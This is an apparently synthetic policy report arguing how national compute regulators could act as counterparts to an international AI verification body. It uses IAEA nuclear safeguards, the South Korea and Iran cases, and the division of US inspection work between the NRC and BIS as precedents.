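# National compute regulators as counterparts for international verification of AI agreements

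## What a national counterpart does in international inspections

Governments that agree to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence will each want evidence that the others are complying. Verification means checking a state's compliance without relying on its word alone. Most of the evidence is in the country under inspection, much of it in the facilities and records of private firms. An international inspectorate therefore needs a national counterpart, a domestic body that collects the state's records, has legal power over the firms and receives the inspectors.

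The best-known example of a national counterpart comes from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA builds its checks on each country's state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). Several proposals for AI copy this arrangement, with a new international AI agency in the IAEA's place. Research on AI verification has so far focused more on what inspectors would examine than on who would let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more than twenty verification methods but leaves open which organisations should carry them out.

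### Why inspectors would look at chips

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Proposals for verification usually focus on compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. Trained models, and the data and code used to make them, are files that fit on hardware a person can carry.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the argument in the form that later work repeats. Large-scale computing is detectable because thousands of chips in one place draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can prevent someone from getting chips. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and calculate what they can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on the same properties.

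A register could also record new chips as they leave the factory, because only a few firms control key steps in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one firm (ASML) makes the most advanced lithography machines, and one (TSMC) fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

Chips already in use are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only sites large enough to confirm from public sources, gives locations for just 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A domestic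 authority with legal powers can locate chips more easily by demanding the addresses. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors often need to locate a chip before they can establish what it is doing, though better security features inside chips might one day remove the need.

Compute is still an imperfect basis for verification, because as chips and algorithms improve, a violation requires less and less hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden facilities will therefore be the first part of any control system to break down. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see its role as overseeing the newest systems while others prepare defences.

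### From declaration to finding

Verification starts with a declaration, in which a state formally tells the other parties or an international body what it holds or does. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations with thousands of high-end chips would declare what they own and what they use it for.

Inspectors then have to establish that the declared facts are true and that the state has left nothing out, or in nuclear terms, that the declaration is "correct" and "complete". The IAEA's governing board affirmed in 1992 that the agency must verify both, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). Completeness is much harder to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a building they visit, but they need other sources to find buildings they don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*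 (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that require little or no access from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

Suppose a state declares 40,000 chips at a site and the inspectors count 38,600. The missing 1,400 may be under repair, in transit or scrapped, or they may be in an undeclared data centre. Such discrepancies are expected in nuclear accounting, where the model text for IAEA agreements requires states to have procedures for cases in which the shipper's and receiver's measurements differ. Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses for AI. The inspecting side would ask for clarification, then investigate the particular point, then demand more intrusive checks, and finally call for a temporary halt to the data centre or a partial penalty.

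The inspection process ends with a finding, the inspecting body's own conclusion about whether the state has complied. The IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. The agency had drawn it for 74 countries at the end of 2022, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). An unfavourable finding carries no punishment of its own. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) gives the example of Iran, where the IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council, and the pressure on Iran came from the sanctions that followed.

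### The four jobs

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) describes the jobs a nuclear authority does for inspectors. Four of these jobs carry over to data centres with little change.

A national counterpart collects records from firms. A nuclear authority needs to know what each site received, produced, shipped, lost and still holds, in a format that lets it total the figures across sites. A counterpart for AI would want the same running account of chips from data-centre operators, cloud companies, and probably from chip sellers as a cross-check.

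Firms will not always volunteer such records, so the counterpart uses its legal power to obtain them. The IAEA regards the licence as one of the most important tools for this. A state can require a company, as a condition of operating, to report its stock, admit inspectors and keep the electricity and lights on for the IAEA's installed equipment. Firms that need no licence are harder to deal with, since the authority has to find them and explain their duties. The AI equivalent would be a developer that rents all its computing power and owns no data centre.

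The national authority arranges inspectors' visas, gets their measuring equipment through customs and makes sure the site is ready. It also uses regulations and licence conditions to require in advance that the company give inspectors access. Without this preparation, a visit can fail for practical or legal reasons that inspectors may be unable to distinguish from concealment.

The counterpart also has to answer the inspectors' questions. If 1,400 chips are missing, for example, it must get an explanation from the operator and produce the repair invoices. How it responds is evidence too. Baker and colleagues note that a host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation by a company on its territory sooner than a foreign inspectorate would. Suspicion therefore falls on the company if the government reports the violation, but extends to the government if it stays silent.

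### Why inspectors go through the state, and why they cannot take its word

States, rather than companies, are parties to international agreements of this kind, so Wasil's remark that the IAEA ensures "companies" do not violate international agreements is imprecise. In a safeguards agreement, the state accepts inspection of nuclear material on its territory and must then write that obligation into its own law before any operator has to obey it. An international body has no courts or police in the country and cannot withdraw an operator's licence. It also needs the state's consent to be there. Wasil and colleagues class inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers as methods that work only if the host state grants access.

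Inspectors walk through plants that companies run and read the operators' records. Their right to do so comes from the state's promise to allow inspections, so when an operator obstructs them, they complain to the state.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the body supplying the figures belongs to the government under inspection. A government that wanted to cheat could tell its regulator what to report, and a company or another arm of the government could deceive an honest regulator. The nuclear rules address this by requiring the IAEA to verify the national system's findings. The agency's work must include "independent measurements and observations", and it must reach its own conclusions. The IAEA must also take account of how well the national system works, so a competent counterpart can reduce the inspectors' work but cannot replace it.

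### What the data would reveal

"Compute data" covers several kinds of information, and they differ a good deal in what a foreigner could do with them.

| Kind of data | What inspectors would use it for | Why a state or firm may want to withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Matching the chips in a building against the maker's shipping records | Totals show a country's AI capacity; serial numbers can expose how an owner obtained its chips |
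| Location | Choosing where to inspect | An enemy could pick military targets from the list |
| Owner | Adding up one owner's chips across many sites | Holdings hint at a firm's plans, and some owners may be armed forces or intelligence services |
| Workload (what the chips compute) | Checking, for example, whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit | The evidence can include model weights, algorithms and users' data |
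| Customers | Learning who rented the chips | Client lists are trade secrets and may include government bodies |
| Site security | Judging whether anyone could tamper with cameras or seals | Guard routines and network layouts would help a thief or saboteur |

Baker and colleagues rank ownership declarations, which would include information about data centres, as less sensitive than declarations of use, because model weights and algorithms are directly valuable to whoever steals them, while a list of data centres is less directly useful to a rival. They acknowledge the targeting risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent is a fair argument for disclosing locations, but a weaker one for disclosing customers or site security, which a state could reasonably guard even after publishing every address.

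The conflict is sharpest over workload data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance may also make the state less secure. They plan for the hard case, where a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI. An agreement that only counted chips would avoid most of this problem, but it would reveal nothing about what the chips were used for.

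### Two claims about who should do the work

On one view, the natural counterpart for AI would be a compute authority, a proposed domestic regulator that would mainly register and oversee AI compute. Its relationship to an international AI agency would be roughly like a nuclear regulator's relationship to the IAEA.

People who hold this view often add that an export-control agency, which licenses or forbids sales of sensitive goods abroad, could not act as the counterpart. They argue that such an agency treats compute data as security-sensitive and exists to keep sensitive things away from foreigners. In the United States, the export-control agency for AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Department of Commerce.

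The claim that BIS cannot work with foreign inspectors and the claim that a new compute regulator is needed require separate evidence. Even if BIS could work with inspectors, a compute authority might still be the better choice, because export licences give the government control over chips that leave the country, while inspectors would mostly care about chips that stay. If BIS could not, a new regulator might still be unnecessary, since an existing ministry might serve. The IAEA recommends a single authority for all nuclear safeguards work but accepts that some states split the job, and it notes that in countries with little nuclear activity the authority sits within ministries of science, environment or health.

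Nuclear practice counts against the broadest version of the export-control claim. The IAEA reports that many states place their safeguards authority within a regulator that also handles import and export controls. Its sample organisation chart puts security, safeguards and exports in a single unit, and in one of the five countries it surveyed, safeguards staff also spent time on nuclear export licensing. One office can evidently work on both export control and international inspections. The chart does not settle the narrower question of whether an agency whose main work is export control could also work on inspections.

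Cases where inspection worked, or where a government refused it, can help show whether the obstacle was the agency, the data, or who the inspectors were. For example, an export-control agency might refuse to hand over a list of serial numbers. If another ministry in the same government would release the same list to the same people, the obstacle is the agency, and a compute authority might solve the problem. If no ministry would release the list to any outsider, the obstacle is the data, and a new regulator would inherit it. If the government would show the list to an ally's inspectors but not to a rival's, the obstacle is who the inspectors are. More than one of these can be true at once, so the most informative cases are those in which only one of the three changed.

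## Nuclear safeguards: how a state authority reports to the IAEA

Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed nearly the same inspection agreement, modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The model's 116 paragraphs set out a state's obligations to the agency and what the agency may do in the country. The agreement covers all uranium, plutonium and thorium in peaceful use there, whoever owns it, except material still at the mine or ore mill.

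### What the state sets up

Under the agreement, the state must run an SSAC. The state first divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". An area can be a whole plant or part of one, as long as staff can measure everything that crosses its boundary and count what is inside. The state must also ensure that each area has accounting records, which show every change in stock, and operating records, which show how staff calibrated instruments, took samples and prepared their counts. Operators keep both for at least five years.

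The state uses the records to prepare its reports to the IAEA. It must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It must then report each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The state must also send a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests that material has gone missing, or if a barrier has changed so that someone could now remove material.

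These national systems exist to watch companies and individuals. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from about 1974, reports that experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 to draft guidelines for the systems concluded that an SSAC guards against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". Their list leaves out the government, because the IAEA is responsible for detecting diversion by the state itself.

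The model agreement also protects secrets, which is relevant to the argument about compute data. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises without taking them away. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can account for the material entering and leaving it. Governments therefore accepted inspections more than fifty years ago even though they considered nuclear data sensitive.

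Military work gets a much wider exemption. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that its treaties allow, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA the total amount and composition of its unsafeguarded material, but the agency has no say over the military activity and receives no classified information about it. The same exemption in an AI agreement would leave a large gap in verification, because military AI is one of the things rival governments would most want to check.

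### One accounting period

An accounting period runs from one full count of the stock to the next. The closing count of one period is the opening inventory of the next. The operator logs each movement of material into or out of the area and the state reports it, so anyone with the records can work out what should be there on a given day. This running total is the book inventory.

At the end of the period, the operator's staff count and measure everything on site. The result is the physical inventory. The state sends the IAEA a material balance report, with an itemised list attached, within 30 days of the count. Inspectors come during the count or soon after it. They update the book inventory from the plant's records, compare those records with the state's reports, and use their own measurements to check the list against what is on site. The IAEA then tells the state its conclusions for each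 area.

The central figure in that conclusion is "material unaccounted for" (MUF), the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. The formula is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening physical inventory, X is everything added during the period, Y is everything removed, and PE is the closing physical inventory.

The same arithmetic works for a data centre. The first column of figures below shows an invented operator that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000. The second column shows the same site with 400 deliveries left out of the records.

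| Entry | All deliveries recorded | 400 deliveries hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening count (PB) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Received (X) | 20,000 | 19,600 |
| Shipped out (Y) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Book inventory | 115,000 | 114,600 |
| Closing count (PE) | 114,600 | 114,600 |
| Unaccounted for (MUF) | 400 | 0 |

In the first case, the national authority has 400 chips to explain. If 300 went to a repair firm and nobody logged the shipment, the operator can correct its records. The other 100 remain unresolved until someone finds them or the inspectors draw their own conclusion.

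The second case is worse. The same 400 chips are somewhere else, but they never entered the books, so the balance closes at zero and an inspector who looked only at this site would find nothing wrong. Nuclear accounting addresses this problem with "transit matching", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes. The agency compares the shipments one site or country reports with the receipts the other reports, and asks for more information where they disagree. For chips, the sellers' records would serve this purpose. Matching would still miss chips that a smuggler had kept out of both sets of records.

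### What carries over to chips

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. A plant that handles uranium powder or dissolved plutonium can never account for its material exactly, because scales have errors and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. If such a reprocessing plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium in a period, one standard deviation would be 8 kilograms, the top of the range that the agency's 1970s article gives as enough for a bomb.

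The glossary's rule is much stricter for areas that hold only countable items, such as fuel assemblies. MUF there should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem that should be investigated. This rule would apply to data centres. Chips can also carry serial numbers, so inspectors could detect that an operator had swapped one chip for another, which a count alone would not show.

A chip register would also need to weight its entries, as nuclear accounts do. INFCIRC/153 converts nuclear material into "effective kilograms", so a tonne of uranium enriched to 5 per cent counts as 2.5 effective kilograms and a tonne of natural uranium as 0.1. This keeps inspectors' attention on the material closest to use in a weapon. Chips also differ widely in computing power, so 1,000 old ones should count for less than 1,000 new ones.

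The comparison does not extend to how chips are used. Nuclear accounting can detect the diversion that the treaty is meant to prevent, because a bomb-maker has to remove plutonium from its sealed store. But a chip can do prohibited work without leaving its rack. If an operator uses 50,000 declared chips to train a model that an agreement prohibits, the year-end count will still be correct.

How much this matters depends on the agreement. Verifying a cap on the number of chips in a country would take little more than good accounts. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes limits on pre-training computation as its working goal, as a stand-in for rules about dangerous AI, which nobody yet knows how to write. To check such a limit, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed, from logs or cryptographic checks, and nuclear material accounting has no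 equivalent.

### Krawec's mapping of IAEA tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each tool, she considered how technically difficult the AI version would be, whether one country could build it alone, who would want it and how soon it could exist. Among the three tools she discusses in detail, the more a tool would reveal, the lower she rates it.

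She rates a database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or firm. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States already volunteer extra trade data to the IAEA, and AI developers already publish documents about their models, but a firm can stop at any time.

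The "Hardware Inventory Report" would be a confidential list of every chip, server, memory unit, storage unit, network device and cooling system in a data centre, the AI equivalent of the itemised stock list in nuclear accounting. Krawec finds the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low because there is no central verification body with the power to make firms hand over the list.

That objection is fair for an international agency acting alone, but Krawec's sketch leaves out the national authority. In it, developers or data-centre operators report directly to a central authority, whereas a nuclear operator would report to its own government. A country could pass a law this year requiring its data centres to submit hardware inventories, even with no treaty in force. Anyone abroad would still need an agreement to see the inventories, but a state can create the power to compel, which Krawec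 finds missing, on its own.

### How a good national system changes the inspections

INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections for each type of plant. The limit for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, it is 30 × √E person-days a year, but never less than 450, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in effective kilograms. Quadrupling the material from 400 to 1,600 effective kilograms therefore doubles the limit from 600 to 1,200 person-days.

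Below the inspection ceiling, the IAEA decides how much to inspect partly by how well the national system performs. It looks at whether reports arrive on time, whether they agree with the inspectors' own results, and how much material is unaccounted for (MUF). It also considers how independent the plant operators are of the state's accounting system, since an authority close to the operators is a weaker check on them.

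The IAEA's 1970s article distinguishes states that check only whether operators can keep proper accounts from states that continuously verify the accounts. For the second group, the IAEA's board accepted that the agency could verify the stock less often and aim to detect only larger missing quantities. If a state's work slipped, the agency could return to full inspections. According to the article, nobody had quantified how much a stricter national system improved the IAEA's conclusions, so the looser verification came mainly from negotiation.

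The quality of a national system can still affect its country's inspections, according to IAEA guidelines (2021). A state can ask for a peer review, in which IAEA staff and outside experts spend three to seven working days examining its laws, records and procedures. The IAEA carried out 24 of these reviews in 23 countries between 2004 and 2021. The reviewers also look at import and export controls, so a good nuclear counterpart has to get those right too.

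But unequal treatment can cause friction. In 2013 the IAEA's head gave the board a report on planning safeguards for each state as a whole. Member states asked for clarification, and the agency replied with the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The EU told the board in 2026 that it supports the approach. An AI agency that inspected one country less than its rival because it trusted the first country's regulator more should expect to defend the choice in detail.

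The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) recommends that, to be trustworthy, a national regulator be completely separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear activities or uses nuclear material. For AI, this would count against putting the compute regulator inside a ministry that subsidises data centres or runs its own supercomputers. It would count less against using an export-control agency, whose independence from the industry would depend on what else its ministry does.

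### South Korea and the undeclared experiments

For its first decades, the IAEA focused on nuclear material that states had declared. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a full safeguards agreement was in force. According to the IAEA, Iraq and later events in North Korea showed that focusing on declared material was not enough. In May 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. Under the protocol, a state must also describe research and sites that its ordinary accounts did not cover.

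South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. In its first declaration, that August, the government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 0.2 grams, some of it enriched to 77 per cent. The government also acknowledged that researchers had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. It had reported none of this to the IAEA at the time.

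The government said the scientists had acted on their own, without its knowledge. If so, the national system had failed at its main task, which was to catch a group inside the country working without permission. If officials had known, South Korea had knowingly given the IAEA incomplete reports. Outsiders could not easily tell which was true, because the institute belonged to the state. The technical office that supported South Korea's national safeguards inspections was also part of the institute until later in 2004, when it moved to a separate organisation. An authority housed with the people it inspects may miss things, and foreigners have less reason to believe it when it says it missed something.

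In November 2004 the IAEA's head called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern, but said that the quantities were not significant and that he had no indication the experiments had continued. The board did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, probably in part because the government had disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated afterwards.

The government disclosed the laser work when it had to declare its research as well as its stock. Better counting would not have exposed it, because the missing quantity was a fraction of a gram and INFCIRC/153 lets a state exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium from safeguards. Similarly, if a team at a national laboratory trained a prohibited model on properly registered chips, the chip accounts would not show it. A compute authority would therefore need the right to question government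 laboratories about their projects, and enough independence from them to use that right.

### Iran and a state that resists

Article 7 of Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains the standard duty to maintain a national accounting system for nuclear material. Formally, the IAEA therefore has the same kind of counterpart in Iran as in any other state with a comprehensive agreement. The problems in Iran's case came from the government above that counterpart.

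The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board that September referred to undeclared locations in Iran, including some where the agency had detected nuclear material. It also complained that Iran had passed a law placing conditions on its cooperation with inspectors. The United States was not a neutral source, having joined the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that June, but on the undeclared locations it was citing the IAEA head's own assessment. A law restricting cooperation with inspectors also binds the national authority, so even skilled staff cannot open a site that parliament has told them to keep closed.

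The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. They still needed access to the damaged sites and, above all, to the stocks of enriched uranium. The agency therefore had no closing count for the accounting formula, and without one nobody can calculate how much material is unaccounted for, however complete the earlier records are.

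The negotiations had also moved to a higher level. The IAEA's head signed an agreement that September with Iran's foreign minister, because the obstacle was a political decision that only the government could change. Likewise, if a government turned against an AI agreement, its compute authority could not let inspectors in, though it could still keep the records in order and stay in contact with them.

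INFCIRC/153 gives the agency some leverage against a government that refuses to cooperate. A state may reject individual inspectors, and extra "special" inspections normally need its agreement. But the board can demand urgent action before a dispute is settled. If the IAEA finds that it cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, the board can report the state to the Security Council without proving that it diverted anything. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) is a report from the head of the agency to both the board and the Security Council. An AI agreement could copy this reporting rule, so that a government would face consequences for keeping inspectors out even if no other violation were proven.

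Even good information does not determine what other countries will do. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, favours an international agency for AI and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he points out that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it. He thinks the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would plausibly have prevented the crisis if it had still been in force. If so, inspections need a political agreement around them to do much good.

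The remaining dispute about Iran was over its intentions. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed on whether it had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't measure the way they measure enriched uranium. Brundage expects similar gaps in AI. Inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but the largest thousand would be much harder, and they might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down automated research. There could also be less time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate after a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, although he allows that the most dangerous activities could take months. If they take closer to hours, a national authority that reports changes within 30 days of the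 end of the month would be far too slow.

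## The United States under IAEA inspection: a nuclear regulator and an export-control agency

The United States is one of the few countries where two kinds of national counterpart can be compared directly, because it divides its IAEA work among several agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, receives inspectors at those sites. BIS, the export-control agency, receives them at most other private firms in the nuclear business. Both agencies belong to the same government and deal with the same inspectorate. If an export-control agency could not do this work, we would expect BIS to pass on less information than the NRC does, or to refuse visits that the NRC would allow.

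### The voluntary offer and what it leaves out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. During the negotiations, several industrial countries complained that inspectors would interfere with their nuclear firms and might learn trade secrets, while American competitors would avoid both problems. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), the United States responded in 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants. The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in 1977, and it took effect in December 1980.

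The agreement follows the IAEA's model text but gives the host far more discretion. US officials decide which civilian plants are eligible, excluding any with "direct national security significance". The IAEA picks from that list and may pick none. The NRC describes the routine in *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. When a company applies to build a plant, the NRC nominates the plant for the list. Federal agencies check whether it has a national security role. The State Department then sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA.

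An agreement like this cannot support the IAEA's broader conclusion. The agency draws that conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, as the United States noted in *Implementing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a paper for the treaty's other members. According to the NRC, the IAEA instead gives the United States an annual conclusion about the accuracy of its declarations for the plants the IAEA has selected.

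The US Additional Protocol, in force since 6 January 2009, covers many more firms. The United States accepted the entire model text but added a national security exclusion. The protocol applies "excluding only instances where its application would result in access" to activities of direct national security significance or to associated locations and information, as quoted in the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official article-by-article analysis, says the protocol is meant to help the IAEA better detect undeclared activities in states without nuclear weapons and contains no disarmament commitments.

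The United States has accepted IAEA checks without this exclusion in one place, its Caribbean territories. Their separate agreement omits it, as the NRC notes in *International Safeguards*, even though the territories include the naval base at Guantanamo Bay. The United States probably gave up little by agreeing to this, because White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, counted only 25 organisations in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands that would have to report, and holders of this kind normally use no more than one effective kilogram of material.

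### The NRC and the plants it licenses

Once the IAEA selects a plant, the NRC notifies the owner in writing. The US government then has 45 days to send the IAEA the plant's design information. An initial inventory is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the IAEA selected the plant.

10 CFR Part 75, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, sets out the owner's duties. The owner must describe the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how staff measure and count the material. The owner must also tell the NRC about certain changes to the plant 180 days before work starts. A similar rule for AI might require an operator to give notice before adding a hall of chips or rewiring the network between chips, since either could change what the site can train.

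The United States sends the IAEA the same accounting reports as other countries. Owners file them through the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the national database at the centre of the American SSAC. Owners already use it for domestic reports, so much of what the IAEA needs comes from a system that the United States would run anyway. In *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, Hanks, an NRC analyst, lists automatic production of the IAEA's standard reports among the upgrades to the database. A chip register kept only to satisfy a treaty would lack this advantage, and its errors might go unnoticed for longer because nobody in the country would rely on its figures.

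The NRC can enforce the inspection duties by writing them into the licence as an amendment, which it can impose by order if the owner does not agree.

The IAEA notifies the State Department of its inspections, the NRC informs the plant, and an NRC employee stays with the inspectors throughout. The plant may admit only people whose credentials the NRC has confirmed. If someone arrives claiming to be from the IAEA, the plant must phone the NRC within an hour. The inspectors can examine records, watch staff take measurements, obtain duplicate samples and use their own instruments.

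The NRC also has rules for withholding information from IAEA inspectors. By default, it passes on everything the owner reports, but an owner can ask it to let inspectors read a particularly sensitive document only in the United States, as the model agreement allows for plant designs. Where the agreements allow, the NRC can withhold design and location details entirely, but not accounting reports. Security rules that affect inspectors go into the plant's file only to the extent the NRC requests.

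The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both protect sensitive data, and the NRC still sends the IAEA detailed accounts of uranium stocks. Objecting to BIS because it treats data as sensitive would therefore mean objecting to the NRC too.

### BIS and the rest of the industry

Many firms in the nuclear business never handle nuclear material. Some make centrifuge parts, and others mine uranium or research fuel reprocessing. The Additional Protocol covers them because a secret weapons programme would need the same parts, ore and knowledge.

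The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates these firms under the Additional Protocol Regulations, which begin at 15 CFR 781. According to the bureau's *U.S. Additional Protocol*, the rules apply to everyone in the country except at sites that the NRC or its partner states regulate and at locations belonging to the Departments of Energy, Defense and State or the CIA. The reports are short. A manufacturer of centrifuge rotor tubes gives its name and location, briefly describes its operations and estimates its current annual production. A laboratory describes its project and says where the work takes place. Both reports are due by 31 January and cover the previous year.

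The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also handles reports from firms it does not regulate. In its *Additional Protocol* guidance, the NRC tells its licensees to send their forms to the Treaty Compliance Division at the Department of Commerce, which is part of BIS. The department runs the national reporting system, which also collects data from the NRC and the Department of Energy. BIS staff draft the US declaration from this information, other agencies vet it, and BIS delivers it to the IAEA, according to the bureau's 2021 proposal to revise its *Additional Protocol Regulations*.

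Some of the information has become public, so handling by an export-control agency evidently did not prevent its publication. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) traces the published information to a draft that President Obama sent to Congress in May 2009. The panel notes that other states had given the IAEA similar information without publishing it.

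BIS has less power over these firms than the NRC has over its licensees. It does not license graphite makers to operate, so it cannot threaten to revoke their licences. Its authority comes from a statute that Congress passed in 2006 to carry out the protocol, and it relies on firms to recognise that they have something to report. A compute authority would have the same difficulty with data centres if the law gave it a register but no licensing power.

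The timetable would be a worse problem for chips. A firm that starts a reportable activity in February 2026 has until the end of January 2027 to tell BIS, and the United States has until 15 May 2027 to tell the IAEA. A developer could train several generations of models in those 15 months. Corrections are slow too. BIS said in its 2021 proposal that when firms amended their reports, other agencies generally could not vet the changes in time for that year's declaration, and that sending them separately was impractical, though it wanted to keep receiving them for its own use. It also proposed to make firms file online, but its web page still asks them to mail paper forms.

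### Whether export data go to the IAEA

The IAEA receives U.S. export data through BIS. Article 2.a(ix) of the Additional Protocol covers trade in the nuclear equipment and materials listed in the Protocol's second annex, such as reactor components, nuclear-grade graphite and deuterium. For each export, the United States reports the item, the quantity, the export date and where the buyer intends to use it. It submits these reports quarterly, and exporters' forms must reach the Commerce Department within 15 days after the quarter ends.

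The duty to report, however, comes from an NRC regulation, 10 CFR 110.54(a). The NRC also licenses exports of nuclear goods, so it is an export-control agency in its own field. BIS collects the forms and enters them into the national system. The quarterly reports therefore show that BIS can pass trade data to an international inspectorate, but they do not give inspectors access to BIS's licensing files on the many other goods it controls.

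Imports are reported only on request. The IAEA asks about an import only to confirm an export that another country has declared, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008). BIS then tells the importer to report. An AI agency could use the same kind of transit matching for chips. If Taiwan declared that it had shipped 5,000 chips to a Texas data centre, the agency could ask its American counterpart whether 5,000 had arrived, without seeing the rest of the country's imports.

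### One visit from request to report

The Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to make visits beyond routine inspection, called complementary access, but not to check American declarations systematically. The IAEA may choose to visit a uranium mine to check for anything undeclared, but it may visit a factory or laboratory only to resolve a question about what the United States declared.

Suppose a company reports that it made 20,000 zirconium tubes for reactor fuel last year, but its brochure advertises 60,000. The IAEA asks the US government to explain, and BIS writes to the company, which normally has 15 calendar days to answer. Under *Complementary access* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the IAEA must give the government a chance to respond before it draws a conclusion or requests a visit, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The explanation may be simple, such as that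 the brochure includes a sister factory abroad. BIS planned to resolve as many of these questions as it could in writing, to avoid visits.

If the answer is not good enough, the IAEA requests access with at least 24 hours' notice. BIS must then notify the company in writing before any visit, as the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires. The company can ask for an advance team to help it prepare, and BIS will send one if there is time. If the company refuses to let the inspectors in, BIS goes to court for an administrative warrant.

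A US host team led by BIS accompanies the inspectors from arrival to departure. BIS may invite other agencies to join, but the U.S. Code's *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access* bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace and mine safety agencies from taking part in visits to private sites. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty visit would not lead to environmental or safety fines. AI companies might ask for copyright or privacy regulators to be excluded in the same way. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* also does not allow inspectors from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism.

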